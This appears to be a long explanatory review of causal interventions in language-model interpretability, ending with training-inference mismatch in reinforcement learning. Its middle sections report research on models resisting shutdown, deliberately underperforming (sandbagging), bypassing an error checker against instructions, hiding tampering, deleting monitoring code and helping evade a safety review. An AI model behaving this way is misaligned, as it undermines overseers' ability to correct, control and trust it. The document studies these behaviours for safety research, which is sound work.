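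One possible cause was a signal at the second "John" that the name had appeared before. A linear classifier could detect this property from a single direction (a fixed pattern across the numbers) in the activation. If that direction caused the failure, removing more of it should have raised accuracy.

| Amount of the direction removed | Accuracy | Correct minus repeated logit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.317 | −0.753 |
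| Half | 0.297 | −0.807 |
| One | 0.290 | −0.859 |
| Two | 0.270 | −0.954 |
| Four | 0.230 | −1.072 |

Accuracy fell at every step. To check whether removing any direction would do the same, Dahiya and Blondin repeated the procedure with three kinds of control: the direction from a classifier refitted on shuffled labels, a random direction at right angles to the decoded one, and five other random directions. All had the same length as the decoded direction, and none of the controls changed accuracy much.

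The researchers fitted the direction on the same 300 prompts they used for the test. This could exaggerate how well the classifier detects the property, but it hardly explains why removing the direction made performance worse. The early drops are small, with only about 8 more prompts wrong after one full removal, so they are weak evidence that the direction was protecting the model. The safest conclusion is only that the direction did not cause the failure.

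Replacing the entire activation at the second "John" with one from a prompt containing a different name there moved the logit difference from −0.753 to +0.200. A random vector of the same length did almost as well, reaching +0.167, so the benefit came from disrupting the activation rather than from supplying another name. Something at that position other than the direction the classifier had found was contributing to the failure.

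Dahiya and Blondin traced much of the failure to 21 of the model's 144 attention heads, which they had selected using separate prompts. They replaced each head's output with its average over prompts in which no name was repeated. This raised the logit difference by 0.80 (95% interval 0.53 to 1.13). In a further test on new prompts, replacing these heads' outputs raised it by 1.09, while doing the same for each of 200 sets of other heads with similar properties changed it by between −0.02 and +0.06.

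Another experiment tested what the heads were doing by changing which name they read at the first mention and leaving the rest of the prompt alone. The model's score for the original name fell and its score for the substituted name rose, so the heads were copying the name they read. The case is less clear in a second model of the same size, trained separately, where the selected heads gained 0.319 and the best comparison set gained 0.316.

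### Components that take over

An ablation can miss a component's contribution when a backup takes over. Kevin Wang and colleagues described backup attention heads in 2022, in a circuit for the same kind of name task. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues gave the wider phenomenon its name and studied it in a language model with 7 billion parameters.

They measured each layer's importance by its direct contribution to the logit of the model's top answer, and by how much that logit changed when they ablated the layer, replacing its output with its output on other prompts. The change should usually be at least as large as the direct contribution, because ablation removes that contribution and may also disrupt later layers. For most prompts and layers, the change was smaller than the direct contribution.

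The researchers found where the compensation came from by repeating the first measurement after an ablation. When they ablated attention layer 18, for example, layer 20 contributed more. Some later MLP layers, which normally lowered the score of the top answer, also lowered it less. The developers had trained this model without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network and might be expected to encourage backups.

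Compensation is usually incomplete. Heimersheim and Nanda, citing the Hydra study, report that it offsets about 70% of the lost effect. At that rate, ablating a component that adds 3 to a logit would lower the logit by only 0.9, and an investigator who ignored effects below 1 would dismiss the component. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured individual attention heads in a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters, using a million tokens of ordinary text. Many heads in later layers had backups, but ablating one of these heads usually still had a small, noticeable effect.

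An intervention can also make a model switch to a different way of computing its answer without removing anything. In *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI that reasons in writing before it answers, add three-digit numbers step by step. They changed a number in one step and checked whether the next number changed to match. On average, it did only 39.3% of the time.

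For one written step, Kang and colleagues then changed the number inside the network instead of in the text. The model mostly followed the altered number when they changed it in layers 5 to 19, and mostly kept its original answer when they changed it earlier or later. They suggest that an early change gives the model time to detect the inconsistency and stop relying on the altered number. If so, a model that keeps its original answer after a change to the text may still have used the written step in the undisturbed run.

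### Two problems with single interventions

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that two problems systematically distort searches for causes inside networks. The first is *overdetermination*, as when Bob received two lethal doses. Both causes are active at once, unlike in the Hydra effect, where the backup grows stronger only after an ablation. Suppose A₁ and A₂ both feed B, whose output cannot exceed 1:

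B = min(1, A₁ + A₂).

If B is 1 whenever component A₁ or A₂ is 1, and both are on, removing just one leaves B at 1. Ablating one component at a time therefore identifies neither as a cause. Removing both lowers B to 0. In a run where both are off, switching on either one raises B from 0 to 1.

Mueller therefore recommends activating components where they are inactive as well as ablating them where they are active. Testing every combination would find all such causes but is impractical in a large network, so he suggests searches that build up a set of components step by step. He acknowledges that nobody had yet demonstrated this kind of simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. The effects of causes in these models usually add together, so removing each cause has some visible effect.

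The second problem is *non-transitivity*: y can depend on B, and B on A, without y depending on A. Mueller illustrates this with a hiker who ducks to avoid a falling boulder. She survives because she ducked, and ducked because of the boulder, but she would also have survived if there had been no boulder. A small circuit can behave in the same way. Suppose A adds 2 to the score of a wrong answer and also activates B, which subtracts 2:

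y = 2A − 2B, with B = A.

When A = 1, the two contributions cancel and y = 0. Ablating B raises y to 2. Ablating A also switches B off, so both contributions disappear and y stays at 0.

Lewis's chain of dependence worked for the two assassins, but here it would count A as a cause of y, when someone fixing a fault needs to know whether changing A changes y. An engineer might trace a failure back through five components and confirm each link by experiment, yet find that correcting the first component in the chain doesn't prevent the failure. A claim about a root cause needs a test of the whole chain, from the proposed fix to the final output.

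Discarding every component that has no effect on the final output removes some that explain how later components work. Earlier research on a small Pythia model had found a feature that helps it continue numbered lists, but had not traced what produced that feature. Mueller searched for components that affected the feature rather than the model's answer. He found early features that detected individual numbers, later ones that detected sequences of numbers, and others that detected increasing sequences. These findings explain how the network builds the feature, but not which of these parts an engineer should change to alter the answer.

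### Where a fact is and where to edit it

Hase and colleagues tested whether finding the component that carries some information shows where to change it, using ROME, a method for editing facts in language models. ROME's developers had used *causal tracing*, a form of patching, to choose which layers to edit. They added random noise to the name of a subject, such as the Space Needle, so the model no longer gave the right answer, then restored activations from the normal run to see which ones brought the answer back.

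Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. They used ROME to replace each fact with a false one at different layers, and measured how much each edit raised the probability of the new answer. Edits generally worked no better in the layers where tracing had located the fact. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13, and at most layers it was close to zero.

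The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%. These figures may exaggerate the contrast between layer choice and tracing, because ROME averaged above 96% at every layer tested except the last. That left little variation for tracing to predict, and much of the variation explained by the choice of layer probably came from poor results at the last one.

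The finding also held when Hase and colleagues tried editing methods other than ROME and other tasks, including erasing facts and strengthening them. On average, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation in editing success, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing results were most closely related to editing success when the task used the same scrambled input as causal tracing, but even then the choice of layer predicted success much better.

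This is strong evidence against using causal tracing to choose which layer to edit, at least for short factual prompts in models of this size. Tracing may still be right about where the network carries a fact. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that builds up in others, so the edit may work in many layers even if only some carry the fact. A successful edit therefore doesn't confirm that the edited layer stored the fact.

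Mueller later suggested that overdetermination and non-transitivity might be part of the explanation. Dahiya and Blondin found a case in which locating a component did help to identify a useful place for a change. In the fully trained Pythia model, they looked for the attention head whose ablation most weakened the preference for the correct name. They then copied that head's trained weights into the same head at the failing checkpoint. The logit difference rose from −0.753 to +0.849, compared with +3.790 in the fully trained model, so the share restored was

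(0.849 + 0.753) / (3.790 + 0.753) = 35.3%.

In two larger Pythia models, the shares were 67.9% and 40.5%. These results are compatible with those of Hase and colleagues, because the new weights came from a model that had already learned the task, and a head can be a good place for a change without being the best one. To find the best place, an engineer has to try the fix in several places and compare the results.

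### Values the network never produces

An ablation or patch can also mislead by giving later layers a value they would never normally receive. The output may then change because the intervention damaged the calculation, even if the network doesn't use the component for the behaviour under study. Zero is a common replacement, but it may be abnormal for many components. An average can be just as abnormal. Mueller cites an example in which the activations of two neurons always lie on a circle, and their average is the centre, a point the activations never reach.

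*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) describes the usual remedy, which is to replace an activation with its value on another real input. Heimersheim and Nanda also recommend this, and prefer using a closely matched prompt to adding random noise. They warn that results from noise depend heavily on the amount. With slightly less noise than the original causal-tracing experiments used, the model may still answer correctly.

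Values from real inputs have drawbacks too. A single replacement gives noisy results, so McGrath and colleagues averaged the effects of replacements from 15 other prompts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a value from one run may also be incompatible with the rest of the run it is inserted into.

The replacement may also introduce new information. If Dahiya and Blondin had taken their heads' outputs from a prompt containing a different repeated name, that name might have displaced the wrong answer and made the heads look responsible. They avoided this by averaging over many names, but an average may again be an abnormal value. Copying the trained weights avoids both problems for the head itself, because the model computes the activation from its own input. Later layers may still receive unfamiliar input.

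Since no replacement is free of these problems, *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends combining several tests. The evidence that a component is a cause is strongest when restoring it brings the behaviour back, ablating it removes the behaviour, and the result holds on new examples. Patching unrelated activations provides a control.

### Improvements that arrive by an unintended route

A patch that damages the model can also look like an improvement. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that a failing model usually gives the wrong answer a high score, so indiscriminate damage may lower that score and narrow the gap to the right answer. To guard against this, Dahiya and Blondin also compared the correct name with an unrelated third one. Replacing the copying heads improved this stricter measure in all four models they tested, but the 95% interval excluded zero in only two.

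In *Beyond Accuracy*, Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026) tested an earlier proposal that language-specific activity in a model's middle layers interferes with its reasoning. If so, suppressing that activity should help the model solve maths problems in many languages. They estimated which directions in the activations varied with language, then weakened them in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-7B and strengthened them in the last layers. They gave the model 250 school maths problems in eleven languages and checked whether each answer was correct and in the language of the problem.

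| Intervention | Correct | In the right language | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.80% | 99.82% | 62.62% |
| Ten directions, highest accuracy | 65.75% | 80.58% | 53.82% |
| One direction, highest joint score | 64.47% | 99.31% | 64.22% |

The most accurate intervention raised accuracy by almost three percentage points, but nearly 12% of all its answers were correct and in the wrong language. Performance fell by 8.8 points when only correct answers in the requested language were counted.

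Punglia and colleagues then tested whether changing the language could raise accuracy without editing activations. They left each problem in its original language but used English or Chinese for the worked examples and the request for an answer. On average across the other nine languages, using English raised Qwen2.5's accuracy by 1.78 points but lowered the share of answers in the right language by 64.71 points. Using Chinese raised accuracy by 3.42 points and lowered that share by 95.45 points. Switching language can therefore raise accuracy about as much as the intervention did.

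This doesn't prove that the language switch caused the intervention's gain. A more direct test would check whether the newly correct answers were the ones in another language. The length limit may also have contributed. Without any intervention, 78.8% of answers in Telugu and 36.8% in Bengali reached the 512-token limit. English usually needs fewer tokens, so a model that switched to it might have had room to finish.

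Punglia and colleagues trained probes to identify language from the activations of four models, then completely removed ten of the probes' directions at one layer. The original probes' accuracy fell to between 24% and 36% in three of the models. But new probes trained on the edited activations were over 99.7% accurate in every model and setting they tried. The original probes had relied on the removed directions, but the same information was available elsewhere in the activations. An investigator who checked only the original probes might have concluded that the model now reasoned without information about language.

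The single-direction edit raised the joint score by 1.6 points, but the researchers chose it as the best of 37 versions and evaluated it on the same problems, so it needs a test on new ones. On another model, GLM-Z1, they left the activations unchanged, used English examples, and added an explicit instruction to answer in the language of the problem. Accuracy rose from 70.76% to 74.62%, and the share of answers in the right language rose from 94.53% to 97.02%.

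## Testing whether a behaviour came from a motive or from confusion

Researchers can edit a prompt without access to a network's activations, so they can use this method on almost any model, for example to find out why it did something alarming. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* imagines a company whose model deletes the code that monitors it. The model may have been confused, perhaps while trying to make the system faster. In that case, a simple filter that blocks destructive actions until a person approves them should be enough. If the model was deliberately escaping oversight, it will look for a way around the filter, so the company needs stronger and more expensive protection.

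The post calls a harmful action a *mistake* if the model didn't realise it was causing harm, and *misalignment* if the model knew the action went against the user's intent and took it anyway. Investigating which one happened is called *model forensics*. A motive here is a simple factor that helps explain a model's behaviour across many situations. It need not be a human-like desire, and according to the post, one part of a network may drive an action while another part represents it as wrong.

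The post lists ten alarming behaviours that had innocent explanations. In one, Claude Opus 4.5 invented search results after researchers fed it defamatory content about Anthropic. It had apparently mistaken the content for an attempt to hijack it, which it had been trained to ignore. The cases were chosen to make a point, so they don't show how often alarming behaviour is innocent. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, complain more generally that researchers studying deception and similar concepts often overinterpret what models do, partly because they use too few causal interventions.

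### Reading the reasoning, then changing the situation

*Model Incrimination* (2026) uses a two-step procedure. Investigators first read the model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, and list what might be driving the behaviour. This reasoning may not reflect what drove the action, so it is only a source of hypotheses. Investigators then test the hypotheses by editing the prompt or the environment in ways that should change the behaviour under one explanation but not another. Since nobody knows the true motive, they check whether independent experiments support the same explanation.

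The paper applies this procedure in six environments where models do something concerning. In one, Moonshot AI's model Kimi K2 Thinking has to add an automatic error checker to a software library and save the change. The library already contains many errors, so the checker blocks the change until the model has fixed them all. In 13% of runs, the model bypassed the checker, against its instructions. Its reasoning often mentioned how much work the fixes would take.

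If the model was avoiding effort, it should have taken the shortcut less often when there were fewer errors to fix, and the rate did fall smoothly as the investigators reduced the number of errors. If the model had mistakenly thought it should leave the errors alone, it should sometimes have recommended leaving them alone when asked, as an outsider, about the situation, but it never did. The paper concludes that the model tends to choose options that take less effort.

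The investigators found it harder to tell whether the model knew it was going against the user's wishes. A model that knew might try to hide the shortcut, so the investigators let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would check. It did not choose the narrower review more often after taking a shortcut than after fixing every error. However, it may have recognised the test, misunderstood the choice, or been willing to take a shortcut but not to hide it.

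The post advises investigators to change their minds very little when a prediction like this fails, unless they have good reason to think the test would have detected the motive. Without a control that provides such a reason, investigators following this advice could keep suspecting bad intent after any number of failed tests. A suitable control would be a model trained to hide its shortcuts and given the same choice of review.

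The paper also studied *reward hacking*, getting a high score in a way the developers did not intend. It reports that this is strategic in leading models but not in weaker ones. Another of its environments is a close variant of a maths test that Aditya and Gerson used in a separate set of four investigations.

| Situation | Behaviour | Model | Main explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improving an email to investors in a company that sells surveillance tools | Tells the investors about the surveillance | Kimi K2.5 | Several motives, of which ethical concern is the largest |
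| Taking a test that an earlier copy of the model has tampered with | Hides the tampering | DeepSeek R1 | Consistency with the earlier copy |
| Finding a secret number from unreliable hints | Reads the answer from a file | Kimi K2 Thinking | Early reasoning about the test itself |
| Taking a maths test where a high score has bad consequences for the model | Gets answers wrong on purpose | DeepSeek R1 | Confusion about what the user wants |

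The tampering case shows how the procedure rules out rival explanations. DeepSeek R1, a model that reasons in writing, found a note from an earlier copy of itself. The copy had replaced the test questions with easy ones so that nobody could assess the model for use in autonomous weapons. R1 then filled in a form with a question about anything suspicious, and it hid the tampering in 46.9% of runs.

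R1 understood that the note was relevant to the question, since it hid the tampering in only 1 of 86 runs when the note said the copy had tampered for fun. If R1 was hiding the tampering because it objected to weapons, it shouldn't matter much who had tampered, but the rate fell to 7.4% when the note came from a whistleblowing employee instead. Rates for other models fell by half at most.

Aditya and Gerson found that R1 expressed doubt about the note at similar rates in the two versions, 12.2% and 16.6%, which is some evidence against another explanation, that R1 trusted a note from itself more. They also made R1 rewrite any sentence about the earlier copy as it reasoned, which lowered the rate of hiding from 46.9% to 33.0%. This is good evidence that the note's source mattered, but weaker evidence for a motive of self-consistency, because the experiment grouped together all sentences about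 the earlier copy, whatever they said.

### Knowing what an edit changed

An investigator who edits a prompt controls its exact text, but not how the model interprets it. The edit is usually meant to change a belief, such as what the model thinks the user wants. It may fail to set that belief, or it may change the behaviour without acting through the belief, and each of these failures breaks one of Woodward's conditions for an intervention.

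The maths test illustrates the first problem. To make the user's wishes clear, Aditya and Gerson added a sentence that gave the goal as measuring the model's maximum mathematical ability. R1 still underperformed in 34.9% of runs, while more thorough edits reduced the rate to about 6% or less. R1 often acknowledged the new sentence in its reasoning but gave more weight to the warning about high scores. An investigator who looked only at the 34.9% might have concluded that much of the underperformance did not come from confusion.

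The secret-number task illustrates the second problem. Kimi K2 Thinking cheated in 76.8% of runs when the prompt described a serious assessment, and in 56.5% when it described a casual game. But the casual version also led the model to reason more often that the task was a puzzle with a hidden trick, which probably encouraged cheating. The assessment framing may therefore have a larger effect than the 20-point difference.

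Changing one cause can also have little effect while others remain as backups. In the investor-email task, Kimi K2.5 disclosed the surveillance in 65% of runs. Changing the surveillance's location from Myanmar to Sweden lowered the rate only to 59%, a drop that could be due to chance. After the researchers removed several other reasons to disclose, including a cue that the company was misrepresenting itself, the same change lowered the rate from 19% to 3%.

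One way to check whether a model has registered an edit is to ask it to justify its actions. Removing the ethically troubling content from the email task cut the share of the model's justifications that included ethical reasons from 84% to 26%, so the model had registered the edit. But the justifications were a poor guide to what drove the behaviour. The model cited protecting investors in every disclosure and legal compliance in 97%, yet removing the ethical content had about three times the effect of any other single edit, lowering disclosure from 65% to 35%.

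Another safeguard is to aim several different edits at the same belief, because they are unlikely to share side effects. Comparing opposite beliefs, as in the earlier tests of reward-seeking, also cancels out any side effects the edits have in common.

### Resistance to shutdown

Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, gave thirteen models a series of simple maths problems. Partway through, the models learned that asking for the next problem would shut down their machine. Across more than 100,000 trials, several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes interfered with the shutdown mechanism so they could finish the task.

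Such behaviour could come from a drive to survive. Researchers at Google DeepMind suspected that the instructions caused it instead, because the model was told both to solve the problems and to allow the shutdown. They rebuilt the experiment and ran each version 1,000 times with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Version | Model allowed the shutdown at once |
|---|---|
| No advance warning | 7% |
| Advance instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
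| Instruction that shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| Same instruction, with a warning that the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Shutdown requested only after the task is finished | 100% |

The researchers counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, including attempts by the model to save its work or submit its answers early, so the 93% of runs that failed in the first row were not necessarily all sabotage. They also tested the last three versions on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, which complied in all 500 runs of each. With no failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate is probably below 0.3%, and with none in 500, below 0.6%.

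The last row is the best evidence against a drive to survive, because such a drive should cause resistance whether or not the task is finished. But it doesn't distinguish confusion from a strong drive to complete the task, since neither gives the model a reason to resist once the task is done. The priority instruction doesn't fully distinguish them either, because it resolves the confusion but is also a stronger order to stop, which could work even on a model that badly wants to finish.

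Schlatter and colleagues found much more resistance under explicit instructions. Some models interfered with the mechanism in up to 97% of trials (95% interval 96% to 98%) even when told not to. Their behaviour depended on how strong and clear the instruction was, and they were less likely to obey it in the system prompt than in the user's message. The Google DeepMind team tried clarified prompts from Palisade Research, the organisation behind the experiment, and agreed that they worked less well than its own. A model told not to interfere may still be unsure what to do about the unfinished task, but a rate of 97% is hard to attribute to ambiguity alone.

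Palisade replied that it had never claimed the models had a drive to survive. It said that both teams now attribute the resistance largely to something like a drive to complete tasks, and that the priority instruction did not eliminate resistance in every model. It also pointed out that researchers can find a prompt that removes almost any behaviour, so finding one reveals little about why the behaviour occurred.

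People still disagree about how much to worry about a model that resists shutdown only to finish a task. The Google DeepMind researchers treat this as a risk of accidents that clearer instructions can reduce, though they don't claim their wording would work elsewhere. Others reply that shutdown gets in the way of almost any goal, so a model that reasons well will keep finding reasons to avoid it, even if each goal comes from a user. How worrying this is depends largely on whether developers can reliably override such reasoning with a written rule. The experiments show that they can in one environment with three models.

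### The dispute over o3

A similar argument applies to *sandbagging*, or deliberate underperformance. In the maths test used by Aditya and Gerson, the model reads in a documentation file that if it scores above 50%, the developers will not deploy it and will train it to forget what it knows about arithmetic. A model that then scores badly may be protecting itself, or it may have taken the file as a hint that the user wants a low score.

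The investigators made two separate edits to clarify the user's wishes, without telling the model not to underperform. The first removed a sentence about seeing whether the model could be deployed, marked the warning as being for developers only, and made the file longer. The second moved the warning into a record of changes to the file, with a note that the developers had taken it out so the model would not see it during testing, but that the policy still applied. With these clarifications, R1's rate of underperformance fell from 60.5% to 4.2%, and o3's from 31.6% to zero.

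To get from these results to a conclusion about o3's motives, the argument needs several premises:

1. If o3 underperforms because it thinks the user wants a low score, it will stop when the user's wishes are clear.
2. If it underperforms to avoid the consequences, it will continue, because the consequences still apply.
3. The edits made the user's wishes clear and changed nothing else that affects o3's behaviour.
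4. After the edits, o3 stopped underperforming.
5. Therefore, o3 had underperformed because it was confused about the user's wishes.

A researcher who had worked on an earlier, larger study of o3 objected that some combination of edits can nearly always remove a behaviour, even from a model deliberately trained to underperform, so the behaviour's disappearance is not evidence of confusion. The investigators replied that they had designed the edits for R1 and applied them to o3 unchanged, so they had not searched for edits that worked on o3.

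That answers the objection about searching, but premise 2 is still doubtful. A model may want both to avoid the consequences and to do what the user asks, and stating the user's wishes more clearly may change which motive it acts on. The investigators made this point about the earlier study, in which o3 underperformed less as its instructions became more explicit. They said the pattern fitted both confusion and a motive, and their own result fits both too.

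Premise 3 is also uncertain. The investigators accept that o3 might have read the "developers only" label as an order to ignore the warning. The second edit avoids this problem, but it reveals to o3 that the developers tried to hide something, which might make o3 suspect a trap.

The premises also leave out the possibility that both causes are necessary. The consequences might give o3 a reason to underperform, and the ambiguity might let it treat underperforming as acceptable. Removing either would then stop the behaviour, so an investigator who removed only the ambiguity would blame confusion, and one who removed only the consequences would blame self-interest.

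The critic's main evidence came from varying the consequence of a high score. When the consequence was only something like an updated spreadsheet, lost points or a change in EU regulation, o3 did not underperform significantly under any of seven versions of the prompt. The investigators objected that the usual prompt mentioned deployment, so only a warning about deployment would conflict with it and cause confusion. They asked for the same comparison with the mention of deployment removed from the usual prompt.

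The critic had already run this test. With a minimal prompt that didn't mention deployment, the original warning still lowered o3's accuracy by 10.6 percentage points. With a prompt that asked for maximum performance, a warning about not being deployed lowered accuracy by 5.1 points, and a warning about forgetting arithmetic lowered it by 14.4 points. The investigators agreed that these results answered their objection. The two results from the maximum-performance prompt are only modestly significant and come from a large set of comparisons, but the result from the minimal prompt is much stronger (p < 0.001).

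The two sides turned out to be closer than they had first seemed. The investigators withdrew their statement that confusion fully explained o3's behaviour, and said they were less confident about o3 than about R1, partly because they could not read o3's full reasoning. The critic claimed only that avoiding the consequences explains some of the underperformance. How much it explains is still unclear. The two studies' figures aren't directly comparable, because one study counted runs with underperformance, the other measured lost accuracy, and their documentation files differed.

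Two more edits could help settle this by making the user's wishes conflict with the model's interests. In the first, the user clearly wants a high score, but a high score prevents deployment. In the second, the user clearly wants a low score, perhaps to collect wrong answers for testing a marking program, but a low score prevents deployment.

| What drives o3 | User wants a high score, which prevents deployment | User wants a low score, which prevents deployment |
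|---|---|---|
| Doing what it thinks the user wants | High score | Low score |
| Securing deployment | Low score | High score |

A model with both motives would fall in between. The existing experiments resemble only the first version, and their results conflict. Before running either version, the investigators should ask separate copies of o3 what the user wants, to confirm that the edits worked. If o3 follows the user in both versions but underperforms when the user's wishes are unclear, confusion was at least a necessary part of the original behaviour.

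The critic also worried about accepting confusion as an explanation too easily. A model can reason its way to the conclusion that the user wanted whatever the model was inclined to do, and a capable model with bad intentions would benefit if investigators routinely accepted that explanation.

### Varying many factors at once

Single edits show what matters in one situation. *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, applies the same idea on a much larger scale. The researchers identified 12 factors that might influence whether a model acts against its operators' wishes, and built 11 environments in which they could switch each factor on or off independently. They ran more than 600,000 evaluations on 23 models with random combinations of factors. Randomising measures each factor's effect across many settings of the others, so researchers are less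 likely to miss a factor that other causes sometimes mask.

Six of the twelve factors were strategic, meaning they should matter to a model pursuing its own goals. They included threats to the model's continued operation and whether anyone was monitoring it. The other six included the date of the scenario and explicit instructions not to misbehave. Strategic factors accounted for about half of the changes in behaviour overall, and for between 30% and 70% in most individual models. Giving the model explicit goals and creating a conflict between its goals and those of the people in the scenario each raised the rate of unsanctioned behaviour by a factor of roughly 1.5.

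These results suggest that confusion doesn't explain everything, since confusion alone gives no obvious reason for models to misbehave more when their goals conflict with people's. But UK AISI acknowledges that the even split depends on which factors the researchers chose. The results also don't show why goal conflict matters. A model may be acting against people to pursue its goals, or the conflict may draw its attention to an opportunity to misbehave.

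### Automating the investigation

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called CHIVE that automates much of this work. It collects 30 responses from a model to each of tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and a second model looks for unexpected behaviour. An agent then runs 5 to 15 experiments on each behaviour, editing the prompt and measuring how this changes how often the behaviour occurs. A separate judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

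In one example, Google's Gemma-3-27B misread a short function that picks a random number. With the inputs 10 and 2, the function returns numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 responses. The inputs were named "max" and "min". After the agent renamed them "a" and "b", Gemma made the error in 1 of 30 responses. Other names that suggested a range also caused the error, and other neutral names suppressed it, so the evidence that the names misled Gemma doesn't depend on a single edit.

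The written explanations may still be incomplete or partly wrong, so Karvonen and colleagues test other methods only against the measured results. They turn each experiment into a claim that a particular edit changes the behaviour's rate by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. The gap between the thresholds reduces chance errors but doesn't eliminate them: with 30 responses before and after an edit, a real change of 30 points would be measured as 15 or less about one time in nine. They also filter out edits that change several things at once and effects that don't reproduce.

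They used these claims to test whether tools that read a model's activations help to explain its behaviour. Claude Opus 4.8 read a transcript and a claim and estimated the probability that the claim was true. It did this either from the transcript alone or with up to five uses of one of three tools:

- An *activation oracle* is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.
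- A *natural-language autoencoder* describes an activation in ordinary words.
- A *sparse autoencoder* breaks an activation down into features, each with a short description.

None of the tools improved the predictions. This was true for both target models, and whether GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions. Another model searched overnight for better prompts and settings, but the result didn't change. The researchers excluded activation patching and other interventions because using them could come close to running the experiment itself.

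The tools affected the predictions, but they missed the relevant information or misled the predictor often enough to offset the cases where they helped. In the random-number example, one tool gave a useful clue by describing Gemma as probably generating a number "between min and max". The tools generally described both the part of the prompt in question and the behaviour, which the transcript usually showed already, but they rarely connected the two. The natural-language autoencoder explicitly described one as causing the other for only 0.6% of the true claims.

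The finding matters for forensics because Anthropic, where most of the researchers work, uses such tools in its published safety assessments. In a summary of the study, Karvonen and colleagues discuss one assessment's statement that a model considered it legitimate to bypass its permissions. The statement is reassuring only if the model would have respected its permissions had it considered bypassing them illegitimate, and activations alone provide little evidence for that. The researchers recommend treating causal claims based on these tools as suggestive until someone tests them by intervention.

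CHIVE mostly finds simple behaviours, such as coding mistakes and odd choices in stories, and the tools may work better on more sophisticated ones. They helped in earlier tests, where researchers trained models to hide a quirk and asked an investigator to find it. They can also give signs that a model has recognised a test or is concealing something, which may be worth knowing even if it didn't cause the behaviour.

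CHIVE identifies which part of a prompt triggers a behaviour, but not necessarily the motive. One model was willing to help an employee secretly avoid a safety review, and CHIVE traced this to an instruction to be "direct, honest, and bold". The model may have misunderstood the instruction or used it as an excuse. Deleting the instruction wouldn't show which, because the behaviour would stop in either case. The model's written reasoning might suggest which is more likely, but when the researchers ran CHIVE on models that reason in writing, the causes of many behaviours were hard to predict even from the reasoning.

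## Why reinforcement learning runs collapse: one failure, several proposed causes

Most of the failures so far occurred in models that had finished training, but training can also fail. A reinforcement learning run trains a model on a grader's scores for its answers. The scores may rise for hundreds of updates, or steps, and then collapse, sometimes almost to zero.

Poor settings and faulty graders can both cause a collapse. Since late 2025, researchers have also debated a less obvious possible cause, a small numerical mismatch between two pieces of software. One group attributes the collapses to rounding, another to the size of the updates, and a third to the mismatch itself. Each group has an experiment in which removing its suspected cause kept a run going.

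### Two engines with the same weights

Most reinforcement learning systems use two programs, because generating text quickly and computing gradients call for different software. An *inference engine* such as vLLM generates the answers, and a *training engine* such as FSDP computes the updates. Both load the same weights, so they should agree on the probability of each token. But their probabilities differ slightly, because computers round each intermediate result and the two engines add numbers in different orders. Researchers call this difference the *training-inference mismatch*.

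The mismatch is tiny for most tokens and large for a few. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example in which the language model Qwen3-8B writes "The problem states that there exist real numbers". The training and inference engines agree closely on most of these words. After "states", however, the inference engine generated "that", while the training engine assigned a 56% probability to a colon and a line break.

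Let μ(y|x) be the inference engine's probability of answer y to prompt x, π(y|x) the training engine's probability of the same answer, and R(x, y) the reward. The correct gradient is an average over answers drawn from π:

correct gradient = E[ R(x, y) ∇ log π(y|x) ], with y drawn from π.

But the inference engine writes the answers, so the gradient that the system computes is

actual gradient = E[ R(x, y) ∇ log π(y|x) ], with y drawn from μ.

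E is the average over prompts and answers, and ∇ log π(y|x) is the change in the weights that would make answer y more likely.

For example, suppose a prompt has two possible answers, A and B, and both earn a reward of 1, so there is nothing to learn. The training engine (π) gives each a probability of 50%, but the inference engine (μ) writes A 52% of the time. With respect to the model's logit for A, ∇ log π is 0.5 for answer A and −0.5 for answer B. If answers were drawn from π, the average update would be 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0. Because they are drawn from μ, it is 0.52 × 0.5 − 0.48 × 0.5 = 0.02, so training raises A's logit anyway. Practical algorithms first subtract the average reward, which removes this particular error but not the bias in general.

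Multiplying each answer's contribution by the *importance ratio*,

ρ = π(y|x) / μ(y|x),

removes the bias. In the example, A gets a weight of 0.5/0.52 and B a weight of 0.5/0.48, and the two contributions cancel again. The difficulty is that a long answer's ratio is the product of the ratios for all its tokens. If each of 1,000 tokens has a ratio of 1.01, the answer's ratio is about 21,000, and this one answer dominates the update. Engineers therefore cap large ratios or discard the tokens or answers that have them. This makes the gradient less erratic but brings back some of the bias.

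### Finer rounding

*Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that the root cause is the number format. BF16, the usual format for training, uses half of its 16 bits to cover a very wide range of sizes. The older FP16 format covers a much smaller range but rounds eight times more finely. The next number after 1 is about 1.0078 in BF16 and 1.00098 in FP16.

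They first measured the mismatch without any training. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, wrote answers to competition maths problems, and the training engine then computed the probability of the same answers. In BF16 the mismatch grew quickly with answer length, while in FP16 it was about 24 times smaller.

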